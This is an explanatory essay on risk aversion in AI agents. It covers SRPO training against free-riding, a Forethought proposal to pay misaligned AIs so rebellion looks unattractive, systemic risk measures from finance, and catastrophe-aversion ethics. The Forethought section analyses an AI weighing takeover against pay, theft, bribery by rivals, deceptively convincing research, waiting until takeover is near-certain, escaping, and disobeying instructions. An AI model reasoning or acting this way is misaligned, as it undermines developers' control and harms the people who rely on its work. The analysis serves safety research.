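The original pair does better than two risk-averse players because it rarely does the job twice. But if workers and free-riders meet at random, their average combined utility is about 1.14, lower than that of the risk-averse players. Strategic risk aversion therefore helps in this game when an agent doesn't know whom it will work with.

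The result also depends on whether one player's effort can replace the other's. Suppose the job gets done only if both players work, with everything else unchanged. Risk-neutral players each work about 94% of the time and succeed in 88% of attempts. Extremely risk-averse players each expect the other not to work, so each works only 12% of the time, and they succeed in about 1% of attempts. Theorem 4.5 still holds, because two players who both rarely work have equal costs. This is the structure of the stag hunt, a standard game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player cooperates too.

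### Experiments with trained agents

Qu and colleagues turned the objective into a learning algorithm, strategically risk-averse policy optimisation (SRPO). Each agent trains with an adversary in its partner's place. The adversary learns to reduce the agent's reward but is penalised for behaving differently from the real partner. The baseline is independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a widely used algorithm in which each agent learns for itself. Both algorithms were trained on the same amount of experience in each environment, and the main test paired agents with partners they had not trained with.

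In a grid world based on the video game Overcooked, two agents shared rewards of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each agent lost 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. IPPO always produced a pair in which one agent avoided moving and left the work to the other. Free-riders from different pairs did badly when paired with each other. With SRPO at τ = 10, both agents contributed, and they scored higher than the IPPO agents with both familiar and new partners. Free-riding persisted at small values of τ and disappeared at larger ones.

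In the game of tag, two chasers shared a reward for catching a runner. SRPO chasers did slightly worse than IPPO chasers in the conditions they had trained in, but they lost little performance with a new partner or a new runner, while the IPPO chasers' performance dropped sharply. Qu and colleagues attribute SRPO's slightly worse results in the training conditions to the game's structure, which does not satisfy the conditions of Theorem 4.1.

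In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to coordinate through limited hints. In a reduced four-player version, SRPO agents again had more stable results with unfamiliar partners.

**Debate.** Pairs of small language models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) worked on school mathematics problems over three rounds, and each saw the other's previous answer. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if both models answered correctly. SRPO beat IPPO in all six pairings of different models, by 3% to 19% in relative terms, with the largest gain from 71.1% to 84.8%. Trained models also gave more correct answers themselves when their partner was an untrained model from another family.

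The cooking results are the best evidence for the theory, because that task has private costs and shows free-riding directly. The debate mainly tests whether a model can resist a partner's mistakes. Qu and colleagues compare SRPO only with IPPO, including versions of IPPO that explore more randomly, and not with agents trained on a varied population of partners or agents that minimise the tail of their own losses. The experiments therefore show that this kind of caution helps, but not that it helps more than other ways of making agents robust.

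### Bystanders of the shared task

All of these results assume that the agents share a reward, so a failure that hurts the partner also hurts the agent. The objective does not include harm to anyone outside the group. If the two robots damage a bystander's floor in proportion to their total force, raising τε from 0 to 1 increases the damage by 20%. The runner in Tag is also outside the group, and it is worse off if the chasers cooperate well.

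Strategic risk aversion also does not make an agent guard against a danger that does not come from other players. In the shield example, A's losses depend on the hazard, not on B's actions. The adversary can change only B's behaviour, so it cannot hurt A. If this were A's only form of risk aversion, A would do nothing, just as a risk-neutral agent would.

### Modest pay or a risky rebellion

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers aversion to one's own losses in an agent with no shared goal. A future AI system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and may try to take control from people because it has nothing to lose. The paper proposes that developers pay such systems for their work, so that they have something to lose, and train them to be risk-averse about their own resources. The training is meant as a backup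 in case attempts to give an AI good goals fail.

The recommended form of risk aversion is CARA over the AI's wealth in dollars, w. Its utility, 1 − exp(−αw), never exceeds 1. With α = 0.01, $394 gives a utility of 0.98, so control of the whole universe would add only about 0.02.

Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring almost unlimited resources, and failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects to receive a promised payment x with a probability of only 51%, because people might break their promise. The expected utilities are

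- rebel: 0.50 × 1 = 0.50
- cooperate: 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x))

Cooperation is better if exp(−0.01x) is below 1/51, that is, if x exceeds 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20. Forethought rounds this up to $394. This is the present value of all future pay, equivalent to about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts future income at 10% a year. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand 98% of what it could gain by rebelling.

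More generally, if the AI expects payment with probability p and a successful rebellion with probability q, the required offer is

x > (1/α) × ln( p / (p − q) ).

If the AI's confidence in payment rises from 51% to 90%, the payment it requires falls from $394 to $81. If q is at least p, no payment is enough when the prize for success is unlimited. An AI with α = 0.000001 would be nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000 but would still accept an offer of about $3.94 million. Forethought therefore argues that training does not need to hit a precise level of risk aversion.

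A CARA agent's caution does not depend on its wealth, so an AI with CARA preferences would be no more inclined to rebel after saving its pay than before.

An agent that minimised the CVaR of its own losses at a tail level of 10% would be indifferent between rebellion and cooperation in the main example, whatever the offer, because it considers only the worst tenth of outcomes and both options have at least a 49% chance of leaving it with nothing. If the chance of payment rose above 90%, it would cooperate for any positive wage, provided rebellion still had at least a 10% chance of failure. Such an agent therefore needs much more trust that it will be paid than a CARA agent does, but with that trust it would accept a very small wage.

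### Theft and other safe ways to do harm

A risk-averse AI avoids rebellion because rebellion might fail, and this gives it no reason to avoid harmful acts that are almost sure to succeed. Forethought illustrates the problem with an AI that can either accept $394 with a probability of 51% or steal $10 with a probability of 99%. At α = 0.01, theft has an expected utility of 0.09 and honest work 0.50, so the AI works. As α grows, however, $10 becomes nearly as good as $394, and the AI pays more attention to which prize is more certain. The two options are equal when

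0.99 × (1 − exp(−10α)) = 0.51 × (1 − exp(−394α)),

which gives an α of about 0.072. Any AI more risk-averse than this steals the $10.

The problem remains at the recommended α of 0.01, where an AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing anything above about $70 to the offer of $394. A lower α raises this limit, but it raises the price of cooperation in the same proportion, so the AI would always prefer a near-certain theft worth more than about 18% of the minimum offer. Higher pay hardly helps. Even an unlimited salary would raise the limit only to $72 if the AI still saw just a 51% chance of receiving it. Greater trust helps more, since an AI that is 95% sure of receiving its $394 would turn down a 99% chance of stealing anything less than about $283. Better detection also raises the limit, by making theft less certain.

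The same logic applies to bribery. Forethought points out that a rival cannot outbid the developer if the AI thinks it has only a 50% chance of receiving the rival's money, even if the rival offers the whole universe. But a more credible rival could outbid the developer with a small offer, since the AI prefers a 60% chance of $180 to a 51% chance of $394. Forethought expects developers to be more credible than outsiders, because they can build a record of payment and because the AI may suspect that an outside offer is a test.

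Bad work can also be a safe option for an AI. If it receives money whenever people approve its research, it may write something convincing but wrong, and the people who rely on it bear the loss. One remedy is to pay a basic wage for cooperation and add a bonus years later, when people can judge the research properly, which gives the AI a reason to do good work. The delay raises the required payment. At a 10% discount rate, an offer of $394 must rise to about $633 if the AI has to wait five years.

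### When rebellion looks like the cautious choice

Several objections to the proposal describe situations in which taking control would reduce the AI's own risk. The most direct is that the AI could accept its wages while rebellion is dangerous, then take over once success is almost certain. An AI that is sure of receiving $800 would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%, but a powerful enough system might reach that level.

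Forethought accepts that the argument fails for such systems. It hopes that weaker, risk-averse AIs will first help people make stronger ones safe, for instance by revealing their own misalignment in return for payment. Some critics reply that this delay has a drawback, because a bolder AI might try early, fail and give people a clear warning. Supporters answer that an AI would try only if it had some real chance of success, and that people might dismiss an ambiguous failure anyway. They would rather let an AI spend a small sum freely and see what it buys. Which side is right depends largely on how convincing each kind of evidence would be, and neither side has data on that.

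Another objection is that the risk of cooperating builds up over time. The developer might stop paying, go bankrupt or shut the AI down, so one escape attempt could eventually seem safer than years of dependence. The reply is that a CARA agent cares mostly about its next few hundred dollars. At $10 a day, an AI with α = 0.01 earns $400 in 40 days. If the chance of losing its job is 5% a year and it keeps what it has earned, it would try to escape only if the chance of failure were below about 0.14%. This reply is much weaker if the developer can also confiscate past earnings, because all of the AI's wealth then stays at risk. Letting the AI spend its pay as it arrives would reduce that problem.

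An AI might also rebel to prevent an outcome that it regards as a catastrophe. Forethought considers an AI that faces a 20% chance of a loss equivalent to $2,000, which a successful rebellion would prevent. Under CARA at α = 0.01, the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate, even though rebelling would halve the chance of catastrophe to 10%. If it cooperates, it has a 51% chance of receiving $394, which it can use to soften the loss. This leaves a 9.8% chance of losing the full $2,000 and a 10.2% chance of losing $1,606, which is only about a fiftieth as bad for this AI.

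The calculation assumes that the AI can still receive and spend its pay during the catastrophe. If it cannot, rebellion halves the risk, while cooperation does not reduce the loss. Forethought also warns that risk aversion could make an AI disobey instructions that slightly increase the chance of a very bad outcome, especially if the AI is risk-averse about human welfare as well as its own resources.

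A related worry is that, because people are unpredictable, an AI would face less uncertainty about its long-term goals if it controlled the world. Forethought shows that this raises the required payment very little under CARA. In a version where a successful rebellion is worth only $1,000, the required payment is $392.95 without this uncertainty. Extra uncertainty in the other outcomes, however large, cannot raise the payment above $393.18, as long as that uncertainty is independent of whether the AI rebels successfully or is paid. Payment must still be more likely than successful rebellion.

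### Harm that is also a risk to the agent

The robots and the paid AI are both cautious because the act that would hurt others also exposes them to a loss they could avoid by behaving better. A free-rider depends on a partner who may stop working, and a rebel may fail and lose its wages. Neither agent has to care about anyone else. But their caution no longer protects others if the agent finds a harmful option that is safer for itself, as theft is for the AI and the shield was for A.

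A small change to the shield example shows how much risk A must face before it chooses abatement. Suppose the shield sometimes fails when the hazard strikes, and A then loses the full 100 in addition to the 12 it paid. Abatement still leaves A with a loss of 32. If A minimises its CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes, it switches to abatement once the shield fails more than 20% of the time. A risk-neutral agent that had to choose between the shield and abatement would switch at the same point. If A considers only the worst 2% of outcomes, it switches once the failure rate exceeds 4%.

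When the shield worked perfectly, a smaller tail level did not move A from the shield to abatement. When the shield can fail, greater aversion to its own worst losses makes A give up the shield sooner, which benefits B and C.

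## Theory: risk measures for losses shared by many

An agent's caution about its own losses protects B and C only when the act that harms them also puts the agent at risk. Otherwise, a designer has to measure the losses of everyone affected. Financial mathematicians took up this problem after the crisis of 2007–2009, when distress spread from one kind of financial institution to the next. They define a systemic risk measure as a rule that turns the results of every member of a system, in every scenario, into one number.

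Their papers are mostly about banks, but the mathematics requires only a list of members and a loss for each member in each scenario. For learning agents, a scenario is one possible episode. The designer can read a co-player's loss from its return, but a bystander collects no reward, so the designer has to record the harm to it separately.

### Aggregate, then measure

The most common construction has two steps. An aggregation function Λ combines everyone's losses within each scenario. A single-party risk measure η, such as CVaR, then summarises the combined losses across scenarios:

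ρ(L) = η( Λ(L₁, …, Lₙ) )

The choice of Λ can matter more than the choice of η. Suppose a hazard strikes with probability 10%, and otherwise nobody gains or loses. The table gives the CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes for three aggregation functions. The convex cost squares each party's loss and divides the result by 50, so a loss of 50 counts as 50 and larger losses count disproportionately more.

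| When the hazard strikes | Plain sum | Losses only | Convex cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 200 and C loses 150 | 0 | 150 | 450 |
| C loses 150 | 150 | 150 | 450 |
| A, B and C lose 50 each | 150 | 150 | 150 |

In the first row, the plain sum turns C's disaster into a net gain of 50. The worst tenth of outcomes then contains only episodes in which nothing happened, so the joint CVaR is zero. A joint-tail agent that uses this sum would treat the act as riskless, even though C, a bystander, loses 150. Adding up only the losses fixes this, because A's gain no longer offsets C's loss.

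In *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013) point out that offsetting gains against losses makes sense for an investor who owns the whole portfolio. A regulator, however, usually cannot take one firm's profits to cover another's losses. In *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets*, Biagini, Fouque and colleagues (2015) add that if the plain sum of losses were appropriate, regulators could measure each bank's risk separately, since the banks' individual CVaRs add up to at least the CVaR of their summed loss.

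The losses-only rule still gives the same figure whether C loses 150 or three parties lose 50 each. A designer who thinks the concentrated loss is worse needs something like the convex cost, which is three times as high when C bears the whole loss.

Other aggregation functions reflect knowledge of the system. In *Scalar systemic risk measures and Aumann-Shapley allocations*, Overbeck and Schindler (2021) list one that counts only the part of each loss above a threshold, and one that applies an exponential penalty to members whose failure would endanger the rest. If the penalty's strength is 1, a critical member's loss of 0.1 counts as about 0.105, nearly the same as an equal loss to any other member, but a loss of 3 counts as 19.

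Chen and colleagues also give examples from outside finance. In one, the members are links in a network, their losses are reductions in capacity, and Λ is the smallest reduction in total flow that the network can achieve given those losses. Suppose two robots on a production line each slow by 10 units an hour. The line loses 10 units an hour if they work one after the other and 20 if they work side by side, whereas a plain sum would give 20 in both cases.

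### The axioms, and a worry they exclude

Chen and colleagues define a systemic risk measure by five conditions:

- **Monotonicity.** If every member loses at least as much in every scenario, the risk is at least as high.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- **Convexity.** Mixing two systems gives a risk no higher than the weighted average of their risks.
- **Normalisation.** If each of n members is certain to lose 1, the risk is n.
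- **Preference consistency.** The measure implies a ranking of loss profiles, meaning lists of who loses how much, when each is certain to occur. If one system's profile ranks no better than another's in every scenario, its overall risk must be at least as high.

They prove that a measure meets these conditions if and only if it consists of an aggregation function followed by a single-party measure, each with matching properties. Preference consistency, which has no counterpart in single-firm theory, makes this separation possible.

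A measure that adds up everyone's separate CVaRs violates it. Suppose two accidents each have a probability of 10% and never happen together. If B loses 100 in one and C loses 100 in the other, their CVaRs at the 10% level add up to 200. If B loses 100 in both, B's CVaR is still 100 and C's is zero, so the total falls to 100, even though one party still loses 100 in each accident.

It can still make sense to measure each member's risk separately, for example when members cannot share confidential data. Almen and Dentcheva (2025) study such systems in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*. Each member calculates its own risk, and a further risk measure combines the results, treating the members as scenarios with chosen probabilities. They apply the method to disaster relief, where a central authority distributes resources and each area manages its own response with little exchange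 of information.

In the shield example, the three parties' CVaRs at the 10% level are 12, 60 and 90 if A shields, and 100, 0 and 0 if it does nothing. Shielding is worse than doing nothing if we average the three CVaRs (54 against 33), but better if we take only the largest (90 against 100). Abatement is best under both rules. Neither rule depends on whether B and C suffer their losses together or at different times, because each party's CVaR depends only on its own results.

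A designer may prefer two banks to specialise if diversifying makes each less likely to fail but both more likely to fail together, as in the earlier example. The convexity axiom also rules out this preference if the aggregation function treats the banks alike. When both banks diversify, each bears half of the total loss in every scenario. This equal split is the average of the specialised banks' losses and the same losses with the banks swapped, so a convex function must rate it as no worse than specialisation. For example, if Λ counts losses above the 60 that each bank can absorb, the joint CVaR at 10% is 37.6 with diversification and 70 without it. The k^s cost of simultaneous failures can give the opposite ranking because it is not convex in the banks' losses.

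A designer who worries about simultaneous failures therefore has to either drop convexity or define losses as failures instead of money. *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (2016) develops axioms that do not require convexity but still separate aggregation from risk measurement.

### Allocate, then aggregate

The figure η(Λ(L)) has a practical meaning if η is measured in money. It is the size of the rescue fund that would make the system acceptable if the fund paid out after the losses had spread and somebody had added them up. Biagini and colleagues consider a regulator that can act earlier, by placing capital mᵢ with each member in advance. Systemic risk is then the smallest total that works:

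ρ(L) = inf { m₁ + … + mₙ : Λ(L₁ − m₁, …, Lₙ − mₙ) is acceptable }

"Acceptable" could mean, for instance, that the CVaR of the aggregated loss is zero or less. (Biagini and colleagues count gains as positive, so they write X + m where this formula has L − m.)

Acting early can be cheaper because it can stop a loss from spreading. Suppose B owes money to C, C to a fourth party D, and D to outsiders. When the hazard strikes, B loses 30 and cannot pay C, so C cannot pay D, and D cannot pay the outsiders. An aggregation function that adds up the three missed payments gives 90. If B had held 30 in advance, nobody would have missed a payment. Placing the 30 with D instead would prevent only the last of the three defaults.

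The saving is real only if each missed payment causes separate damage, such as a closed business or a lawsuit. If the same debt passes down the chain without further harm, 30 would also be enough to repair everything afterwards, and the figure of 90 includes that debt three times. Biagini and colleagues note that when Λ does not represent cash, the result is a general level of risk and not a capital requirement.

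For an artificial agent, the closest equivalent of capital is a deposit that its operator makes before it acts, to compensate anyone it harms. Physical reserves, such as a spare battery in a warehouse robot, can serve the same purpose, and may cost less than compensating everyone whose delivery is late when the robot blocks a corridor. Pedersen (2018), in lecture slides on systemic risk, lists three ways to align banks' incentives: capital requirements, a fee for systemic risk and compulsory insurance. A fee or penalty changes an agent's incentives, but it covers a victim's loss only if the money goes to the victim.

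Limits on what an agent may do, such as a speed limit, change the losses themselves, by different amounts in different scenarios, whereas one unit of deposit lowers the uncovered loss by one unit in every scenario. For limits, the designer therefore has to recalculate L for each possible limit instead of solving for m.

A regulator can also allocate capital over time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026), the regulator can add capital to solvent banks at each step to reduce losses from later chains of defaults. The learning algorithm chooses a total budget and then divides it among the banks.

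### Where the money has to be

Biagini and colleagues extend the formula to funds whose total size is fixed in advance but which are divided only once the scenario is known. Suppose B may lose 60 and C may lose 90, in accidents that never coincide, and the system is acceptable only if every loss is covered. If B and C each have their own fixed deposit, the deposits must total 150. A shared fund needs only 90, because it never has to cover both losses at once. If the accidents always coincided, the shared fund would also need 150. *On Fairness of Systemic Risk Measures* (Biagini, Fouque and colleagues, 2019) gives the default fund of a clearing house as an example of such an arrangement.

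If the fund can also take money from members that gain, A's gain of 200 can cover C's loss of 150, and the system needs no capital. Biagini and colleagues show that when such transfers are unrestricted, the natural measure is η applied to the plain sum. Offsetting is therefore justified when somebody will move the money from A to C. Nobody does so in the table above, so the zero in its first row is misleading.

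Overbeck and Schindler prove that, in most of the relevant cases, a measure based on a shared fund is equivalent to one that aggregates first, with a suitable choice of Λ and η. Their main example assigns a penalty of exp(αᵢx)/αᵢ to a loss of x by member i. With the smallest sufficient fund, each member bears a share of the total loss proportional to 1/αᵢ, apart from fixed payments. In Daníelsson and Zigrand's model, investors divide risk in the same proportions by trading.

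A single total also hides where the risk lies. *Set-valued intrinsic measures of systemic risk* (2023) criticizes measures that add capital after aggregation for this reason. *Dual representations for systemic risk measures* (2016) instead uses the set of all capital allocations that make the system safe. Biagini and colleagues suggest that the cheapest allocation could rank members by riskiness, with the riskiest receiving the most capital, although there may be several cheapest allocations.

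Such a ranking can be badly wrong when agents pass losses on. If A shields and the losses-only rule applies, the cheapest allocation at the 10% level is 12 for A, 60 for B and 90 for C. C would rank as the riskiest member, even though C has no move in the game. The formula sets each member's deposit but leaves open who should fund it. If A had to fund all three deposits, it would have the same reason to abate as if it had to compensate B and C in full.

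### CoVaR and marginal expected shortfall

Two widely used measures describe how one member's losses relate to the system's. They condition on different tails.

CoVaR starts from the member's tail. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008), in *CoVaR*, define it as the VaR of the whole system given that member i is in a particular state. The difference between a bad state and a normal one is ΔCoVaR:

ΔCoVaRᵢ = VaR_β(system loss, given Lᵢ = VaR_β(Lᵢ)) − VaR_β(system loss, given Lᵢ = its median)

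CoVaR defines each member's bad state by that member's own VaR rather than by a fixed loss, which makes members comparable. A fixed loss of 100 might be routine for a reckless bank and very rare for a careful one, so conditioning on it could make the careful bank look worse only because the loss is a more extreme event for that bank. Like VaR, CoVaR does not account for the size of losses beyond the threshold, so Adrian and Brunnermeier also define a version based on expected shortfall.

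Marginal expected shortfall (MES) starts from the system's tail. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, define it as a member's losses in the tail of the system's loss distribution:

MESᵢ = E[ Lᵢ, given that the system's loss is in its worst fraction β ]

ΔCoVaR measures how much worse the system's tail risk is when a member is in distress, while MES measures the member's expected loss when the system is in distress. Adrian and Brunnermeier describe ΔCoVaR as a contribution to systemic risk only in a non-causal sense, because it measures whether bad outcomes occur together without identifying whether one caused the other.

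The shield example shows why that qualification matters. The figures below use a 5% tail level, and the system's loss is the sum of the three parties' losses.

| | Do nothing | Shield | Abate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's ΔCoVaR | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| A's MES | 100 | 12 | 32 |
| B's MES | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| C's MES | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Joint CVaR | 100 | 162 | 32 |

When A shields, it loses 12 in every scenario, so its bad state is the same as its normal state and its ΔCoVaR is zero. B and C each have a ΔCoVaR of 150, because their losses coincide with the hazard. A regulator that charged A in proportion to either measure would reward it for choosing the shield, even though that option has the highest joint CVaR.

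The measures work better when the member that causes the damage suffers at the same time, as a bank does when its panicked asset sales drive down prices for everyone, including itself. Even in banking, their interpretation is disputed. According to *Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking* (2026), such market-based measures may largely capture ordinary market risk, and they are more useful for ranking institutions than for setting precise thresholds.

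### Dividing the joint figure by marginal contribution

A designer who wants to charge members for a joint risk needs a rule for dividing it. Most proposals require full allocation, which means that the members' shares add up to the total. The Aumann–Shapley rule scales everyone's losses up together, from nothing to their full size, and charges each member for the increases in joint risk that its own losses cause along the way:

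shareᵢ = ∫₀¹ (rate at which ρ rises with member i's losses, when all losses are at scale γ) dγ

If doubling all losses doubles the risk, the rate is the same at every scale, so the rule reduces to the rate at full size. When ρ is the CVaR of the summed loss, each member's share is its MES, its average loss in the system's worst outcomes.

In the earlier example of two accidents that never happen together, B loses 60 in one and C loses 90 in the other, each with probability 6%. Their joint CVaR at the 10% level is 78, of which B's share is 24 and C's is 54. Alone, B would have a CVaR of 36 and C would have one of 54. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under any measure satisfying their axioms, no group of members is assigned more than the risk it would have as a separate system.

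The rule gives a member the right incentive to reduce its losses. If B cuts its accident loss from 60 to 50, the joint CVaR falls by 4, and so does B's share. Chen and colleagues call these rates shadow prices and propose a tax based on them. The prices differ between scenarios, so a member pays more for losses that occur when the system is already under strain.

The rule can fail where the risk measure has a kink. Overbeck and Schindler show that with the losses-only function, the shares may not add up to the full amount when a member's result is exactly zero, because a small loss raises the total while a small gain does not lower it. Chen and colleagues' version always allocates the full amount but can allow several allocations. If B and C could each lose 60 in the example above, the joint CVaR would be 60, and any share for B between 24 and 36 would satisfy the rule.

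Applied to the losses in the shield example, the Aumann–Shapley rule charges C 90 and A only 12, because it assigns each loss to whoever bears it. An alternative rule charges A for its own losses plus the other parties' share of the joint CVaR, which would lead an own-tail agent to abate. Such charges do not generally satisfy full allocation. If a loss of 150 occurs only when two agents both act, charging each agent for the loss it could have prevented collects 300. Splitting the 150 equally makes the charges add up to the loss, but each agent is then charged for only half of the harm it could prevent.

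### Letting members choose their own capital

*Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (Ararat and Feinstein, 2025) sets members' capital through a game. The designer splits the aggregation function into one part for each member, so that the parts together never overstate the system's health. Each member then holds the least capital that makes its own part acceptable, given what the others hold. In a Nash allocation, no member can lower its capital alone and keep its own part acceptable.

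For example, suppose B and C each lose 60 when a hazard with a 10% chance occurs, and each also loses half of whatever the other leaves uncovered. Each must hold enough to pass a CVaR test at the 10% level. B would need 90 if C held nothing, but C needs at least 60 to cover its own loss. Once C holds 60, B needs only 60 too, so the only Nash allocation is for both to hold 60.

Ararat and Feinstein prove that a Nash allocation exists if capital always helps the member that holds it more than it helps any other member. More precisely, for some number K below 1, K units that a member holds itself must help its part at least as much as one unit held by another member. The allocation is unique if K is also below 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of members. In the example, K is one half and the limit is 1. With eleven members, K must be below one tenth, so uniqueness is harder to guarantee in large,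 closely connected systems.

Under these conditions, no member gains by rescuing another instead of keeping its capital. Ararat and Feinstein prove that if the risk measure is coherent, as CVaR is, every Nash allocation still makes the whole system acceptable. With other measures, every member can pass while the system fails. Their example uses an exponential utility test, in which a result Y passes if the expected value of 1 − exp(−Y) is at least zero. Two banks always have the same result, either a gain of 2 or a loss of 0.5 with equal probability. Each scores about 0.11 and passes. Their combined result is a gain of 4 or a loss of 1, which scores about −0.37, so the system fails.

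The effect on an agent like A depends on how the designer splits Λ. If each member's part contains only its own losses, A needs capital of 12 to shield, and B and C have to provide the other 150. The definition also allows the designer to assign all the losses from A's act to A's part. A then has to hold capital against B's and C's losses too, which gives it a reason to abate if holding capital is costly. The game is about capital and takes everyone's losses as given, so the designer has to identify who caused them.

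### Choices that remain with the designer

The definition of a systemic risk measure does not determine who belongs to the system. In Adrian and Brunnermeier's main specification, the system is the portfolio of all financial institutions, which leaves out the households and firms that depend on them. *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* records debts to outsiders as features of the banks that owe them but does not count the outsiders as members. A designer who copied either choice for a fleet of vehicles would measure the risk to the fleet but not to pedestrians.

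The losses also need a common unit. Adrian and Brunnermeier convert percentage losses into dollars using the market value of each institution's shares. In an earlier draft they used its total assets, which gives more weight to institutions with large debts. Agents may cause delays, injuries and financial losses in the same episode, and adding these up requires exchange rates between them. Positive homogeneity, a further assumption about the unit, implies that a loss of 100 is exactly twice as bad as a loss of 50, even if the larger loss bankrupts the person who bears it.

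Changing the tail level can reverse a decision between two policies. Suppose one policy carries a 10% chance of a joint loss of 60 and another a 1% chance of a joint loss of 300. Their CVaRs are 60 and 30 at the 10% level, but 60 and 300 at the 1% level. The ranking switches at 5%. The tail is also defined by the joint loss, so a severe loss to one person can fall outside it if everyone else is doing well at the time.

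Joint tails are especially hard to estimate because they require several rare events to occur in the same observation. Adrian and Brunnermeier use weekly share returns from 1971 to mid-2013, or about 2,200 weeks. An institution with a complete record has only 22 weeks in its worst 1%, and the worst 1% of those is less than one week. Their main method, quantile regression, uses all the weeks, not just the worst ones, to fit a relationship between an institution's losses and a chosen quantile of the system's. *An Extreme Value Approach to CoVaR Estimation* (Zhou, 2022) uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from the most extreme observations to events beyond them. Both methods rely on an assumed pattern continuing where there is little or no data. A simulator can generate more episodes for artificial agents, but only with the kinds of accident that its designers included.

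Ararat and Feinstein offer a cautious shortcut for a designer who knows each member's own risks but not how often they coincide. For CVaR and some related measures, with aggregation functions that meet a technical condition, the designer can test a capital plan as if all the members' worst outcomes happened together. If every member's part passes, the system is acceptable however the risks are related. For B's and C's 6% accidents, this test would require 90 in total at the 10% level, although 78 would be enough if the designer knew that the accidents never coincide.

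## Ethical theory: which shared losses count as worst

A joint-tail agent tries to lower a group's worst total loss, but the members of the group may want something else. Putting all the danger on a few people sometimes gives the lowest worst-case total. If the total measures human welfare, and some possible futures are worse than no future at all, an agent with this objective can prefer human extinction.

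### Equal risks and simultaneous deaths

In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) identified a conflict between two aims that a safety agency might have: giving people similar chances of dying (risk equity) and preferring many small accidents to one large accident with the same expected number of victims (catastrophe aversion).

Suppose two people face a hazard that kills 0.2 people on average. The agency can divide the risk between them in several ways.

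| Individual risks | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | CVaR of deaths, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1 |
| 10% each, independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 1.1 |
| 10% each, always together | 90% | 0% | 10% | 2 |
| 10% each, never together | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1 |

Moving from the first row to the second makes the risk fairer, but there is now a 1% chance that both people die. An agent that minimised the CVaR of the number of deaths would refuse the change and leave one person with all the risk.

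The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let u₀, u₁ and u₂ be the agency's utilities for zero, one and two deaths. The agency prefers the second row to the first only if u₀ + u₂ > 2u₁, which means a second death adds less harm than the first. Keeney proves that any utility function over the number of deaths must be risk-seeking if it favours equity.

There are good reasons to care about equity. In a companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney observes that a small group often bears the risks of a project such as a power plant while another group benefits. Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, argues that it is better to raise the survival chance of whoever is more likely to die, if the people are otherwise alike. An objective based only on the death toll cannot account for how risk is distributed. The first and last rows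 of the table have identical figures, although one person bears all the risk in the first and the two share it equally in the last.

### When a fairer risk is also less catastrophic

Keeney's result assumes that people's fates are independent, which is rarely true in hurricanes or industrial accidents. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) drop this assumption in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. They show that, with two people and a fixed expected number of deaths, one arrangement is more catastrophic than another exactly when it has a higher probability that both people die.

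Suppose a policy makes two people's risks more equal, so that their new probabilities of dying are p₁ and p₂. Let J be the probability that both would have died under the old arrangement. The policy makes the outcome more catastrophic only if the new correlation between their risks is above

(J − p₁p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

Suppose the old risks were 15% and 5% and the new ones are 10% each. If the old risks were independent, J was 0.75% and the threshold is about −0.03. The policy is then both fairer and less catastrophic only if the new risks are negatively correlated, so that each person is more likely to survive if the other dies. But if a common cause meant that the second person died only when the first did, J was 5% and the threshold is 0.44. Two independent risks of 10% would then be both fairer and less catastrophic than the old risks.

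The conflict always remains if the policy doesn't lower the correlation, and a fairer policy can easily raise it. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system. It evens out differences in driving skill, but a software bug could cause all the cars to have accidents on the same day.

The same threshold applies to two people in a larger group, provided the policy does not change how anyone else's risks are related. Otherwise the outcome is harder to predict, even if we know the correlation between every pair of risks. In one of Bernard and colleagues' examples, three people have pairwise uncorrelated risks of 75%, 25% and 50%. A policy changes the first two risks to 50% each and keeps every pair uncorrelated. The number of deaths becomes more variable, as Keeney's result would suggest, but the chance that all three die falls from one in eight to zero. The CVaR of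 deaths at the 10% level falls from 3 to 2.

Bernard and colleagues also describe the extreme cases. If 1,000 people each face a 1% risk of death, the most catastrophic arrangement is a 1% chance that they all die together. The least catastrophic is a certainty that exactly ten of them will die. A catastrophe-averse agency would choose the ten certain deaths, even though the alternative offers a 99% chance that everyone survives.

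### Surveys of attitudes to catastrophe

In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked members of the public whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others, or let each of the 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. With independent risks, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do. Of 118 respondents, 100 approved of the sacrifice, which is the catastrophe-averse option. But when Keller and Sarin later repeated the study, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

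The later result is more typical, according to *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), which lists 19 results from studies of choices about other people's lives. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, the opposite of catastrophe aversion. Three point to aversion and three are mixed.

In several of the studies, people choose between a certain loss and a gamble. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leads to 400 deaths for certain, and the other has a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths and a one-third chance of none. When the question described the results as deaths, 78% of people chose the gamble, but when it described the same results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. When Druckman later mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain outcome.

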